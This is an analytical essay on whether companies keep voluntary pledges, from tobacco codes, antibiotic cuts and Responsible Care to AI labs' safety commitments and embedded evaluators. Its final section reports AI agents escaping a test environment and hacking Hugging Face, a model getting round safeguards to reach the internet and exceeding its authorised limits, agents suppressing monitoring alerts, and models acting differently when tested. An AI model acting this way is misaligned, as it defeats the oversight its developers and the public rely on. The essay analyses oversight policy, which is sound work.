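Whether a factory meets a concentration limit can depend on where the company measures. Suppose the limit for a drug is 0.1 micrograms per litre, and a factory releases 1,000 cubic metres of wastewater a day containing 5 micrograms per litre. At the pipe, the concentration is 50 times the limit. After the wastewater mixes into a river that carries 100,000 cubic metres a day, the concentration is about 0.05 micrograms per litre, half the limit. In a dry season, when the river carries a fifth as much water, the same discharge would bring the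 river to more than twice the limit.

The Alliance's 2022 manufacturing standard lets companies measure antibiotic levels in the river that receives their wastewater. The stricter level of the WHO's 2024 guidance applies the limits to wastewater before it leaves the site. The Alliance revised its standard in May 2025 to bring it closer to the guidance, according to AMR Insights' *AMR Industry Alliance Updates Responsible Manufacturing Standard, Further Aligning with WHO Guidance* (2025). But none of the companies in the 2026 Benchmark reported meeting the limits in wastewater before discharge.

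Companies can have their products certified by BSI, the British standards body, which sends auditors to the factory. At GSK's site in Worthing, BSI inspected the wastewater treatment and storage areas and interviewed staff. The number of certified products rose from more than 60 in May 2025 to 100 by the end of the year, according to the AMR Industry Alliance's *2025 Year In Review*. Since 1 January 2026 BSI has audited against the revised standard, but certificates under the old one keep their original expiry dates.

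Certification is voluntary, but Britain's National Health Service (NHS) now requires it for antibiotic subscription contracts, according to Pharmacy Business' *NHS requires pharma companies to obtain BSI Kitemark for antibiotic subscription model*. Certification also helps companies meet the terms of Nordic antibiotic tenders. Buyers can thus give a voluntary standard some force without a law, as McDonald's did when it changed which chicken it would accept.

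The Benchmark broadly supports the Alliance's account of progress here. Eight of 17 companies now report whether their suppliers meet the limits, up from four in 2021, while the other nine disclose nothing about their suppliers. Aurobindo, GSK and Sandoz report full compliance at their own and their suppliers' sites. These are the companies' own figures, so a BSI audit is better evidence for the products it covers.

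The companies have come closest to keeping their promise on manufacturing. The Roadmap set more deadlines for it than for any other promise, and outsiders can now inspect the results, although the standard that BSI certifies against appeared two years after the 2020 deadline for setting limits. The Alliance's own milestones for 2025, which also include a prize and several events, are a fair record of its work. But they don't show how much some members' research has shrunk, so the Benchmark's company-by-company figures are more useful.

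### What governments paid

The companies can fairly argue that they never offered to develop loss-making drugs without help. The Declaration asked governments for payments that depended less on sales volume, and the Roadmap suggested lump sums.

Britain has gone furthest. In May 2024 the NHS adopted a subscription scheme that pays a fixed annual fee for certain new antimicrobials, however rarely doctors prescribe them. The NHS has evaluated Pfizer's ceftazidime-avibactam and Shionogi's cefiderocol under the scheme and is making both available under long-term contracts. In the earlier example, fees totalling $100 million a year across all countries would repay the development cost in ten years even if doctors hardly used the drug, but Britain is too small a market to pay that much alone.

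The European Union reached a provisional deal in December 2025 on a different reward. A company that develops a new antibiotic would receive a voucher to extend the market protection of another of its drugs. Governments would not pay the company directly, but health services would pay higher prices for the other drug for longer.

Congress has not passed the PASTEUR Act, which would pay between $75 million and $300 million a year for each qualifying drug. Members first introduced it in 2020 and did so for the fourth time in February 2026, according to ContagionLive's *PASTEUR Act Reintroduced in Congress* (2026). As of February it had never reached a floor vote, and the House sent the new version to committee. A Senate version followed in June and would provide $6 billion, according to the Office of Senator Bennet (2026). If contracts ran for ten years, that would pay for between two and eight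 drugs.

Governments have been slow in other ways too. In October 2026, Fletcher reported in *Governments Asked To Recommit To Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance At Ministerial Meeting* that they were lagging far behind the commitments on resistance they had made at the United Nations in 2024.

The lack of payment explains much, but not all, of the retreat from research. GSK and Shionogi faced the same poor market as Pfizer and Merck and kept developing innovative drugs. Pfizer and Shionogi both have drugs in the British scheme, yet Pfizer no longer has an innovative antimicrobial in development. Companies also did not need public money to review their advertising or to report on their suppliers' waste.

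The companies also did not specify how much research they would do, or how much governments would have to pay in return. Governments therefore could not tell what their money would buy, and a company could always call the payments inadequate. The PASTEUR Act would make the exchange more precise, because the government would pay a company only once it had a drug that scored above a set threshold for innovation and benefit to patients and public health.

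## What separates kept pledges from abandoned ones

The drug companies that pledged in 2016 to fight antibiotic resistance did better on factory waste than on research. Several restaurant chains kept their promises on antibiotics in chicken but fell short on beef. These differences probably depend less on good faith than on what the companies promised, who could check it and what would happen if they failed. The table compares the eight cases on these points.

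| Promise | Who measured | Backstop | Cost to core revenue | Did rivals move together? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarette makers, 1964: no advertising aimed at the young, no unproven health claims | An administrator the companies appointed, later nobody | FTC rules, which Congress partly overruled in 1965 | High | Yes, until Lorillard left in 1966 | Mostly abandoned; a law ended broadcast advertising |
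| Large companies: cut emissions by 2020 | The companies, reporting to CDP | Usually none | Varied | No | 61% reported success; 31% stopped reporting |
| Banks and asset managers: net zero by 2050 | Each member | None | High for lenders to fossil fuel firms | Joined together, set targets separately | Banks' alliance abandoned; asset managers' diluted |
| Oil producers: near-zero methane by 2030 | The companies, aircraft and satellites | EU import limit from 2030 | Low | Partly; signatories pump about 40% of the world's oil | Not yet due; surveyed regions far above the goal |
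| US drug makers: end growth claims for livestock antibiotics | FDA, which approves every label | FDA power to withdraw approvals | Moderate | Yes | Kept |
| US restaurants and meat companies: fewer antibiotics | The companies and their suppliers | None | Low for chicken, higher for beef | No, though several chose similar deadlines | Chicken mostly kept, partly diluted; beef diluted or unreported |
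| Danish, Dutch and British farmers: fewer antibiotics | National databases; in Britain, sales data and trade bodies | Laws in reserve, weakest in Britain | Low at first | Yes, within each sector | Mostly kept, some late; partly replaced by law |
| Drug companies, 2016: antibiotic research, access, clean factories | Their own alliance and an outside benchmark | None | High for research, low for waste | Signed together, acted separately | Research kept on paper at best; waste mostly kept, late |

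A low cost to core revenue best distinguishes kept pledges from abandoned ones, followed by a check that leads to consequences. Both have exceptions, as do the other possible explanations: a credible backstop, rivals acting together, few companies to bind, and lasting outside pressure.

### What the promise costs

Companies mostly kept promises that did not interfere with their main business. Ending the use of antibiotics as growth promoters raised the cost of producing a Danish pig by about 1%. American drug makers stopped marketing antibiotics for growth but could still sell the same products to prevent disease. BP dropped a promise that would have required it to sell less oil, and cigarette makers evaded one that would have required them to stop appealing to the age group in which most people start smoking.

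Methane is the main exception. Oil companies could stop many leaks at no net cost but have not, partly because the owner of a leaking pipe may not own the gas. Companies also keep some expensive promises. GSK kept a large antibiotic pipeline while four competitors cut theirs, and Chipotle has kept strict rules on beef for a decade, probably because it has built its brand on them.

A pledge that costs little to keep may only commit a company to what it was going to do anyway. Cigarette makers, for example, had already withdrawn from American campuses when they promised to stay away. Such a pledge can still have a large effect, as the American pledges on antibiotics in chicken probably did, if the industry had neglected the measure until then.

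### Measurement with and without consequences

Denmark provides the clearest comparison, because its government changed the consequences while the measurement stayed the same. The pig industry publicly missed its 2018 target, but no individual farmer lost anything as a result. Antibiotic use fell only after the government tightened the yellow card limit in 2026. Other things may have changed that year, but use had also fallen sharply when Denmark introduced the card in 2010.

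Tracking violations was not enough to make American alcohol producers follow their own advertising code. The code bars advertisements where more than 28.4% of the audience is under age. The code itself provides for no independent monitoring or enforcement, according to Westling, Gordon and colleagues (2025) in *Harmful Marketing*, a review that favours regulation. In 2002 researchers set up a centre to track who saw the advertisements. From 2005 to 2012 young people still saw advertisements that broke the rule, mainly on cable television, and such placements became more frequent between 2013 and 2018.

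The two-firm example shows why. The deterrent to cheating is the chance of discovery multiplied by the chance that a law follows, so even perfect measurement achieves little without a threat. Companies that missed their 2020 emissions targets faced little threat, because investors and the media hardly reacted.

A penalty is also weak if nobody measures compliance. An American farmer who illegally uses antibiotics for growth can tell the veterinarian that the herd is at risk of disease. The farmer is unlikely to get caught, because no authority records why animals received a drug.

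The American nuclear power industry had both measurement and a threat. Its self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, assesses members' plants. It has twice passed an assessment to the government's nuclear regulator, which then made its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) cites a detailed study that judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The paper adds that the industry had few companies and that regulation limited competition between them, so the threat may not fully explain the institute's success.

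### What studies of Responsible Care found

King and Lenox studied Responsible Care, which American chemical companies adopted in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. The trade association required its members to follow more than 100 management practices but set no emissions standard. A company could meet the pollution code by using less paper in its offices. One board member described the program's enforcement as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company assessed its own progress, and the association had never expelled anyone for poor performance.

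Some chemical companies did not belong to the association, so King and Lenox could compare members with non-members. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's toxic releases by how dangerous the chemicals were, and compared the plant with others of its size and type. Members improved more slowly than non-members in the simpler statistical models. In models that also allowed for fixed differences between firms or between plants, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Members did not improve faster than non-members in any of the models.

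The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so many members did become cleaner. But after 1990 only the non-members began cutting faster. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. If so, comparing the two groups understates what the programme achieved, because it also caused some of the non-members' cuts.

The members also differed from other companies before they joined. Companies with dirtier plants than others in their industry were more likely to join, as were larger and better-known ones. A code that admits anyone is most useful to the companies with the most to hide, and Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, counts such adverse selection among the main problems of industry codes.

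Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, doubted the production figures behind the earlier study, because a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80. They also tried to separate the effect of joining from the reasons for joining, using the circumstances of a firm's other plants. If regulators in New Jersey force a company to clean up a plant there, joining Responsible Care then costs the company less, and its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, although nothing else has changed in Louisiana.

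On average, members' plants did not reduce their pollution per employee any more than similar plants outside the programme. In several versions of the analysis, members' air pollution was 7% to 9% higher, which is more than a normal year's improvement. The method has weak points, since the number of employees is a rough stand-in for output and a company's experience in New Jersey might help its managers in Louisiana.

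The same two researchers found a very different result for safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a cut of 69%. Matching members with similar non-members instead gave an estimate of 0.66 accidents, or roughly 15% on the same baseline. The larger estimate assumes that pressure from pollution regulators pushes firms to join but does not otherwise make their plants safer. That may not hold, because a manager under scrutiny for pollution might well pay more attention to safety too. Even the smaller reduction would save $180 million a year.

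Members may have kept the safety half of the promise because accidents damage their own plants and injure their own workers, whereas much of the harm from routine pollution falls on neighbours. If so, the code worked where it helped companies do what was already in their interest.

From 2005 the programme required members to get third-party certification. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared accidents at member and non-member facilities before and after the change, using data on 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically significant effect. Accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a small benefit. But in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, Andrew King lists impartial checks as necessary, along with pressure from campaigners or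 the threat of regulation. Li and colleagues' result suggests that outside checks alone may not be enough.

### The threat of a law

The American label changes and most of the Danish and Dutch cuts in antibiotic use were backed by governments that could act and had recently shown they would. The cigarette makers' Code, by contrast, lost its force soon after Congress overruled part of the FTC's plan. This is good evidence that a government backstop helps companies keep pledges, but chicken companies and restaurants cut antibiotics when no law beyond the label changes was expected, so a backstop is not always necessary.

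Legal pressure is not always sufficient either. Shell began to retreat from its climate plans while a Dutch court order still required it to cut emissions. The FDA proposed to withdraw feed antibiotics in 1977 but never followed through, so the threat gradually lost its force and manufacturers went on selling them for decades.

The most studied government programme of this kind is the EPA's 33/50, which began in 1991 and was named for its goals of cutting releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% and then by 50%. It was the agency's first voluntary programme and emerged from a search for something quick, cheap and uncontroversial, according to *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work*, an article in *Resources*, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) contrast such programmes with Mexico's Clean Industry Program, in which a firm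 that earns a certificate can delay inspections and possible fines.

The law still seems to have influenced firms' decisions to join 33/50. Innes and Sam found evidence that firms joined to get gentler enforcement, deter boycotts and pre-empt regulation, but no evidence that they joined to attract green customers. They also identified when the programme reduced pollution. Their evidence on motives fits the theory of pledges made under threat, but it also makes the pollution results harder to interpret, because a firm that expects stricter regulation has a reason to clean up whether or not it joins.

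A second problem is that some plants may not take part even though their parent company signed. In *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, Vidovic and Khanna therefore studied plants whose parent companies had committed to 33/50 and examined which of them took part. This avoids counting a plant as a participant just because its parent company signed, but the results may not apply to firms that never signed.

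Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial sites regulated under the Clean Air Act that had committed to police themselves. Sites were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had volunteered without an explicit threat of sanctions. This may be because close inspection helps hold willing firms to their commitments, while threats mainly recruit unwilling ones. Sites with a poor compliance record were less likely to follow through. Sites that volunteered without a threat may have been better run to begin with, so the absence of a threat may not be why they kept their commitments.

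England's Public Health Responsibility Deal had neither close supervision nor a threat. Food companies signed voluntary agreements under it, for example on salt. Buse and colleagues summarise a critique which found that industry had too much influence on the Deal's governing bodies, and that the Deal lacked specific deadlines, proper monitoring and any means of enforcement. Many smaller caterers never took part. The critique covers the Deal's design, not its effect on what people ate.

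Broader reviews have found modest results. *Motivating without Mandates* concludes that the most effective programmes depend on community pressure and regulatory threats, and that the effects studies detect are usually small. *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of “Sustainable” Certification* identified 37 studies of schemes that certify products as sustainable. Of these, 14 used credible methods, and only six of the 14 found benefits. *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective* (2024), which combines 103 studies of 23 programmes, attributes the field's inconclusive results partly to studying one programme at a time. Such studies cannot show whether a programme's rules explain its success or failure.

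### Acting together, and antitrust law

Competitors should find a shared promise easier to keep if they all start at once. American drug makers started together under a common deadline. The Danish farming industry also started together, and it charged farmers for each older pig they raised on growth promoters. But the banks joined their climate alliance together too, and six large American members later left within about a month of each other. Each departure exposed the remaining banks to more political attack, which gave them reason to leave as well. A company can also succeed by starting alone, as Perdue did when it stopped using antibiotics in its hatcheries before McDonald's had asked its suppliers for anything.

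Antitrust law makes it risky for rivals to act together, and even riskier for them to punish a member that cheats. King and Lenox give this as one reason the chemical industry's association had so little power over its members. Cigarette makers and banks faced the same problem and dealt with it differently.

Before announcing their Code, the cigarette makers discreetly checked that the Justice Department would not treat it as collusion. They then gave their administrator power to fine them. In 1969, when they offered to give up television advertising, they asked Congress for legal protection, and Congress passed a law that bound everyone. The banks' alliance instead told members to set their targets independently. This reduced the legal risk, but no bank had promised its rivals anything about coal or oil, so a bank that turned away a coal company could not count on the others to do the same.

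Setting targets independently did not fully protect the asset managers, because Texas and other states still cited their alliance as evidence of collusion. The difference from 1969 is partly economic and partly political. The states argued that less coal meant higher prices, whereas ending cigarette commercials did not raise the price of cigarettes. Congress also wanted cigarettes off television, while no legislature had asked asset managers to restrain coal.

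The FDA avoided the problem by setting the terms and the common deadline itself. When all companies in an industry need to move at once, this is probably safer than a private agreement and more reliable than independent targets. However, it requires a regulator that wants the change.

### Few companies and lasting pressure

A few companies should be easier to hold to a pledge than many, because each can watch the others and a regulator can deal with them all. On antibiotics, the FDA dealt with a few drug makers instead of many thousands of farmers. In the 33/50 program, only a small percentage of firms in any industry took part, but they accounted for a large share of toxic emissions, according to Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*.

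Only nine companies signed the cigarette code, whereas Denmark and the Netherlands succeeded on antibiotics with thousands of farms. Their databases let officials deal with each farm separately. Having few companies seems to help mainly by making checking easier, and good records can do the same.

Companies usually make pledges in response to outside pressure, partly to relieve it. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish between companies. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that after a major crisis, an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more than it had before. The harm fell again once the industry had set up its self-regulatory body. The companies thus got much of the protection they wanted, though other studies found that their pollution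 fell no faster.

King and Lenox compare such a code to a smoke screen. Before it exists, critics can tell careful companies from careless ones by how each responds to pressure. Afterwards, every member can point to the same code. This hides the differences between companies only while outsiders cannot measure what each one does, which is another argument for company-level data.

Pressure can also last for years without achieving much. Campaigners began grading fast-food chains in 2015 and turned to beef in 2019, but McDonald's still replaced its promise to set reduction targets. Political pressure on the banks also lasted, but it pushed them to leave. Promises that are hard to undo need less pressure to sustain them. The American label changes have outlived the lawsuits that helped bring them about, because a manufacturer would need the FDA's approval to reverse them.

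### Pledges as prototypes for law

A weak pledge may still be worth having if it makes a good law easier to pass. It can show that a change is affordable, or produce definitions and records that legislators can use. Danish farmers gave up growth promoters six to eight years before the EU banned the last of them in 2006, and a WHO panel had estimated the cost by 2002. The drug companies' limits on factory waste led to a certified standard, which Britain's health service now requires for some contracts. British farmers cut antibiotic sales by more than half before the 2024 regulations banned routine use, so complying required less change than it would have in 2014.

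Companies that keep a pledge may also start to want a law. In the two-firm example, a firm that holds back while its rival cheats earns 3. A law that forced both to hold back would raise its earnings to 10, if complying cost nothing extra. The cigarette makers' wish for a statute in 1969 had a similar logic, since a statute would protect each company from the others.

The evidence against this view comes mainly from tobacco. Voluntary deals on cigarette warnings may have delayed stronger labels, and industry documents show managers planning voluntary codes to put off legislation. Guidelines under the tobacco treaty now advise governments not to accept a voluntary code in place of a binding rule.

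Whether a pledge helps or hinders a law seems to depend on what the government gives up in return. The FDA kept its power to withdraw the drugs while the manufacturers changed their labels, and said it might use that power if they were too slow. But Congress limited the FTC's powers in 1965, while the cigarette makers were presenting their Code as a reason not to regulate them. A regulator whose powers have been limited cannot easily respond when an industry code fails.

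### How much eight cases can show

Six features, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, but there are only eight cases. Several features also tend to appear together. A government that can threaten a law can usually also collect data, and both are easier in an industry with few companies. The American label changes had nearly every advantage, so their success does not show which of them mattered. Comparisons within a case, such as chicken against beef or the two Danish pig policies, are more informative because much else stays the same.

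The choice of cases also affects this comparison. Cigarette advertising is a well-known case because it went badly, and the Danish and Dutch programmes are well known partly because they kept good records. Pledges that failed without publicity are hard to find. The 320 companies that stopped reporting on their 2020 targets, for example, attracted no media coverage.

A kept pledge may also show very little if it was easy to meet. According to Buse and colleagues, sixteen large American food and drink companies beat their pledge to cut the calories they sold, but a company can beat a target because it worked hard or because the target was modest. Telling which requires a comparison with what would have happened without the pledge.

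The ratings in the table involve some hindsight. Changing chicken production looks cheap partly because companies managed to do it, and antibiotic research looks expensive partly because drug companies cut it. A fairer test would rate the cost before the deadline. This is still possible for methane, since the IEA has already published estimates of what the repairs would cost and the oil companies have until 2030 to make them.

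## AI safety commitments set against this record

Companies in older industries mostly kept promises that required little sacrifice. Since 2023, AI companies have made some promises that are easy to keep, such as reporting what each new model can do, and some that could make them lose their lead, such as halting training until their safeguards catch up. They have a better record on the easy ones. In 2026, though, OpenAI and Anthropic also held back training and releases, which required some sacrifice.

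### What the companies promised

| Promise | Who made it | Main content | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 companies, the last in July 2024 | Test models before release, protect model weights, share information on risks, report capabilities and limits | Nobody |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first | Publish a safety framework; do not develop or deploy a model whose risks the company cannot keep below its own limits | Nobody |
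| Frontier safety frameworks, from 2023 | Individual developers | State which model capabilities trigger which safeguards | Mostly the developer |
| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have | Evaluators the company chooses |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, oversight by a board committee | An auditor the company hires |

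The 2023 White House commitments were supposed to last until regulations covered the same issues. The July text applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that trailed its rivals could release new models without testing them and still keep its word. In September, when eight more companies signed, the White House changed the text to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best.

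The White House accord signed by six AI companies fits on one page. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" in the accord means AI. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties, supervising agency or named auditors, according to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*. Reuters reported that in December the companies also agreed to announce, by the end of the month, a process for stopping models from unexpectedly getting into other computer systems, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

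### How the 2023 promises fared

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

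| Signed | Scores |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Adobe 37%, Palantir 37%, Scale AI 37%, Stability AI 37% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% |

The average score was just over half. The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes technical reports partly to help its members meet such commitments. Membership may have helped them, but they are also the largest developers, with the most staff to write safety documents.

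Scores differed as much between commitments as between companies.

| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Half of the companies make no such models and passed by default; the other half averaged 84% |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% | Every company had joined a forum for this, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government |
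| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Securing model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero, and none scored full marks |

The body of the paper gives an average of 22.9% for model weights, but that cannot be right. The commitment has three indicators, so if eleven companies scored zero and none met all three, the average could not exceed 21%.

A low security score may also mean little, because describing defences in detail helps thieves. The researchers acknowledge this, but note that at least one company had disclosed enough to meet each of the three indicators. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company with excellent security and no public documents would score zero without breaking its promise.

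The method can also overstate how well companies kept their commitments. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if other conduct contradicted it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child abuse there. Documents also cannot show how well a company did the work. OpenAI got full marks for testing, although a whistleblower told the Washington Post in 2024 that the company had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into a week and planned the launch party before it knew the results.

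Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first companies signed, found that most were technically meeting most of the commitments but often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta all paid outsiders to report flaws but excluded tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules, which the vague wording of the commitments allowed. Nobody recorded what the companies were doing before they signed, so these findings cannot show how much the commitments changed their practices.

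### Promises revised under competition

Anthropic's first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge. Under the new version, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

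This is the position of the firm in the opening two-firm example that holds back while its rival cheats, and so earns 3 instead of 6. Anthropic also argues that the public may lose, which cigarette makers could not have said about their advertising. But a pause hurts a company least when it is far ahead, so the new policy keeps the promise when it is easiest to keep and drops it in a close race, when every developer is tempted to cut corners. Anthropic weakened the pledge before it had ever had to carry it out in full, though it did publish the change, unlike the many companies that silently stopped reporting on their emissions targets.

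The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already let the company adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce any adjustment publicly. These conditions make the clause harder to abuse, but OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met them. If every developer had such a clause, one careless release could lead all of them to weaken their safeguards.

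### Holding back in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic then slowed down.

| When | Company | What it held back | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training, for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack |
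| August | Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests by outside firms, and some higher-risk training for several weeks | Its own models' breaches of outside systems during tests |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of most of its capable models | An internal model got round safeguards to reach the internet |
| September | OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits |
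| November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model, for at least six weeks | No incident, by its own account |

The August entries come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The shelved release comes from Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes the other two and reports that OpenAI said its September pause hurt it competitively.

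On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was moving the start of pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January. The delay gives the company time to protect its weights better and to work on alignment, meaning getting a model to behave as its developers intend. Anthropic also began testing a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. It will delay pre-training again if its safeguards are not ready in January, and it is moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and related work, after several dozen in the preceding months, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

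Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic also decides what counts as capability research under the 14-day rule. The post concedes that there is one piece of outside evidence, the October filing for Anthropic's stock market listing, in which the company told investors it had delayed pre-training by more than a month to protect its weights. A false statement there could expose Anthropic to lawsuits, so the delay is probably real. It is less clear whether the delay was expensive. Anthropic still released new models in September and November, and its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though index funds had to buy the stock that day.

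OpenAI's shelved release is easier to verify, because customers would have noticed the product. But most of these decisions followed embarrassing incidents, and regulators were already taking an interest, so they are weaker evidence of what the companies would do under competition alone. The best evidence that a company will give something up before it has to is Anthropic's delay of Mythos, an earlier model, between February and June. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the delay had probably lost the company a significant part of a lead of several months, though this is his own estimate.

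### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check whether Anthropic follows its own safety commitments. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same promise that day. The two companies have since given evaluators access on quite different terms.

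| | METR at Anthropic | Four organisations at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Start | October 2026 | November 2026 |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | A defined question for each organisation |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors have; not customer data or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Staff | Company hardware and office space for six evaluators | Conversations mainly with employees OpenAI has approved in advance |
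| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public | Allowed after OpenAI removes confidential information |

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has the strongest terms at Anthropic that any evaluator has obtained from an AI company. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes them. The terms took some bargaining, since Reuters had reported days earlier that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers published. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, needs approval to publish.

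OpenAI's programme is narrower. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, testing whether models try to undermine their developers' control (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests in a six-week pilot (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR is studying OpenAI's largest current training run, and Goodfire is analysing models as they train, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

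Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to staff. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) quotes her and Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, who called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, noticed that the company's announcement tied the programme to the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord requires only an outside assessor, so OpenAI can plausibly keep it this way, but its September promise is diluted unless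 the pilots grow.

Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly what it could not see, which helps readers of the report judge how far to trust a favourable finding.

### Cost, checking, numbers and pressure

Cost explains much of the record on AI safety pledges. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which is also advertising and does not require them to stop selling any model. Pausing training threatens the main business, and Anthropic revised its pledge to pause. Cost does not explain everything, because no company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI, which would have been cheap. The wording was probably too vague for anyone to feel bound by it.

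Outside checking has improved since 2023 but still leads to few consequences. METR can publish a damning report, but no American authority has a clear power to stop a training run because of it. The nuclear industry's self-regulatory body could refer a failing plant to a regulator, whereas the accord leaves the remedy to a committee of the company's own board. Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their evaluators, and an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest but not the incentive to be lenient.

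Safety is also harder to measure than methane or antibiotics because it has no agreed unit. Measuring a methane leak doesn't change it, but Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI found that models behave differently when they detect a test. In October OpenAI reported that AI agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. An evaluator who relies on the company's logs could therefore miss the most important incidents, and incident counts are useful only if companies find and disclose the incidents.

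The pace of AI development makes checking even harder. A company that misses a methane target in 2030 can fix its leaks in 2031. AI developers release new flagship models every few months, so a four-month assessment may describe a model that customers no longer use. Amodei fears that in six to twelve months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be capable of taking over much of the internet. If he is even roughly right, finding out about a broken promise a year later would be of little use.

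Only six companies signed the accord, which should make them easier to watch, and a regulator could deal with all of them, as the FDA did with drug makers. But the accord does not bind Chinese developers or smaller American ones, and Amodei treats an understanding with China as a separate and possibly much harder step in his plan.

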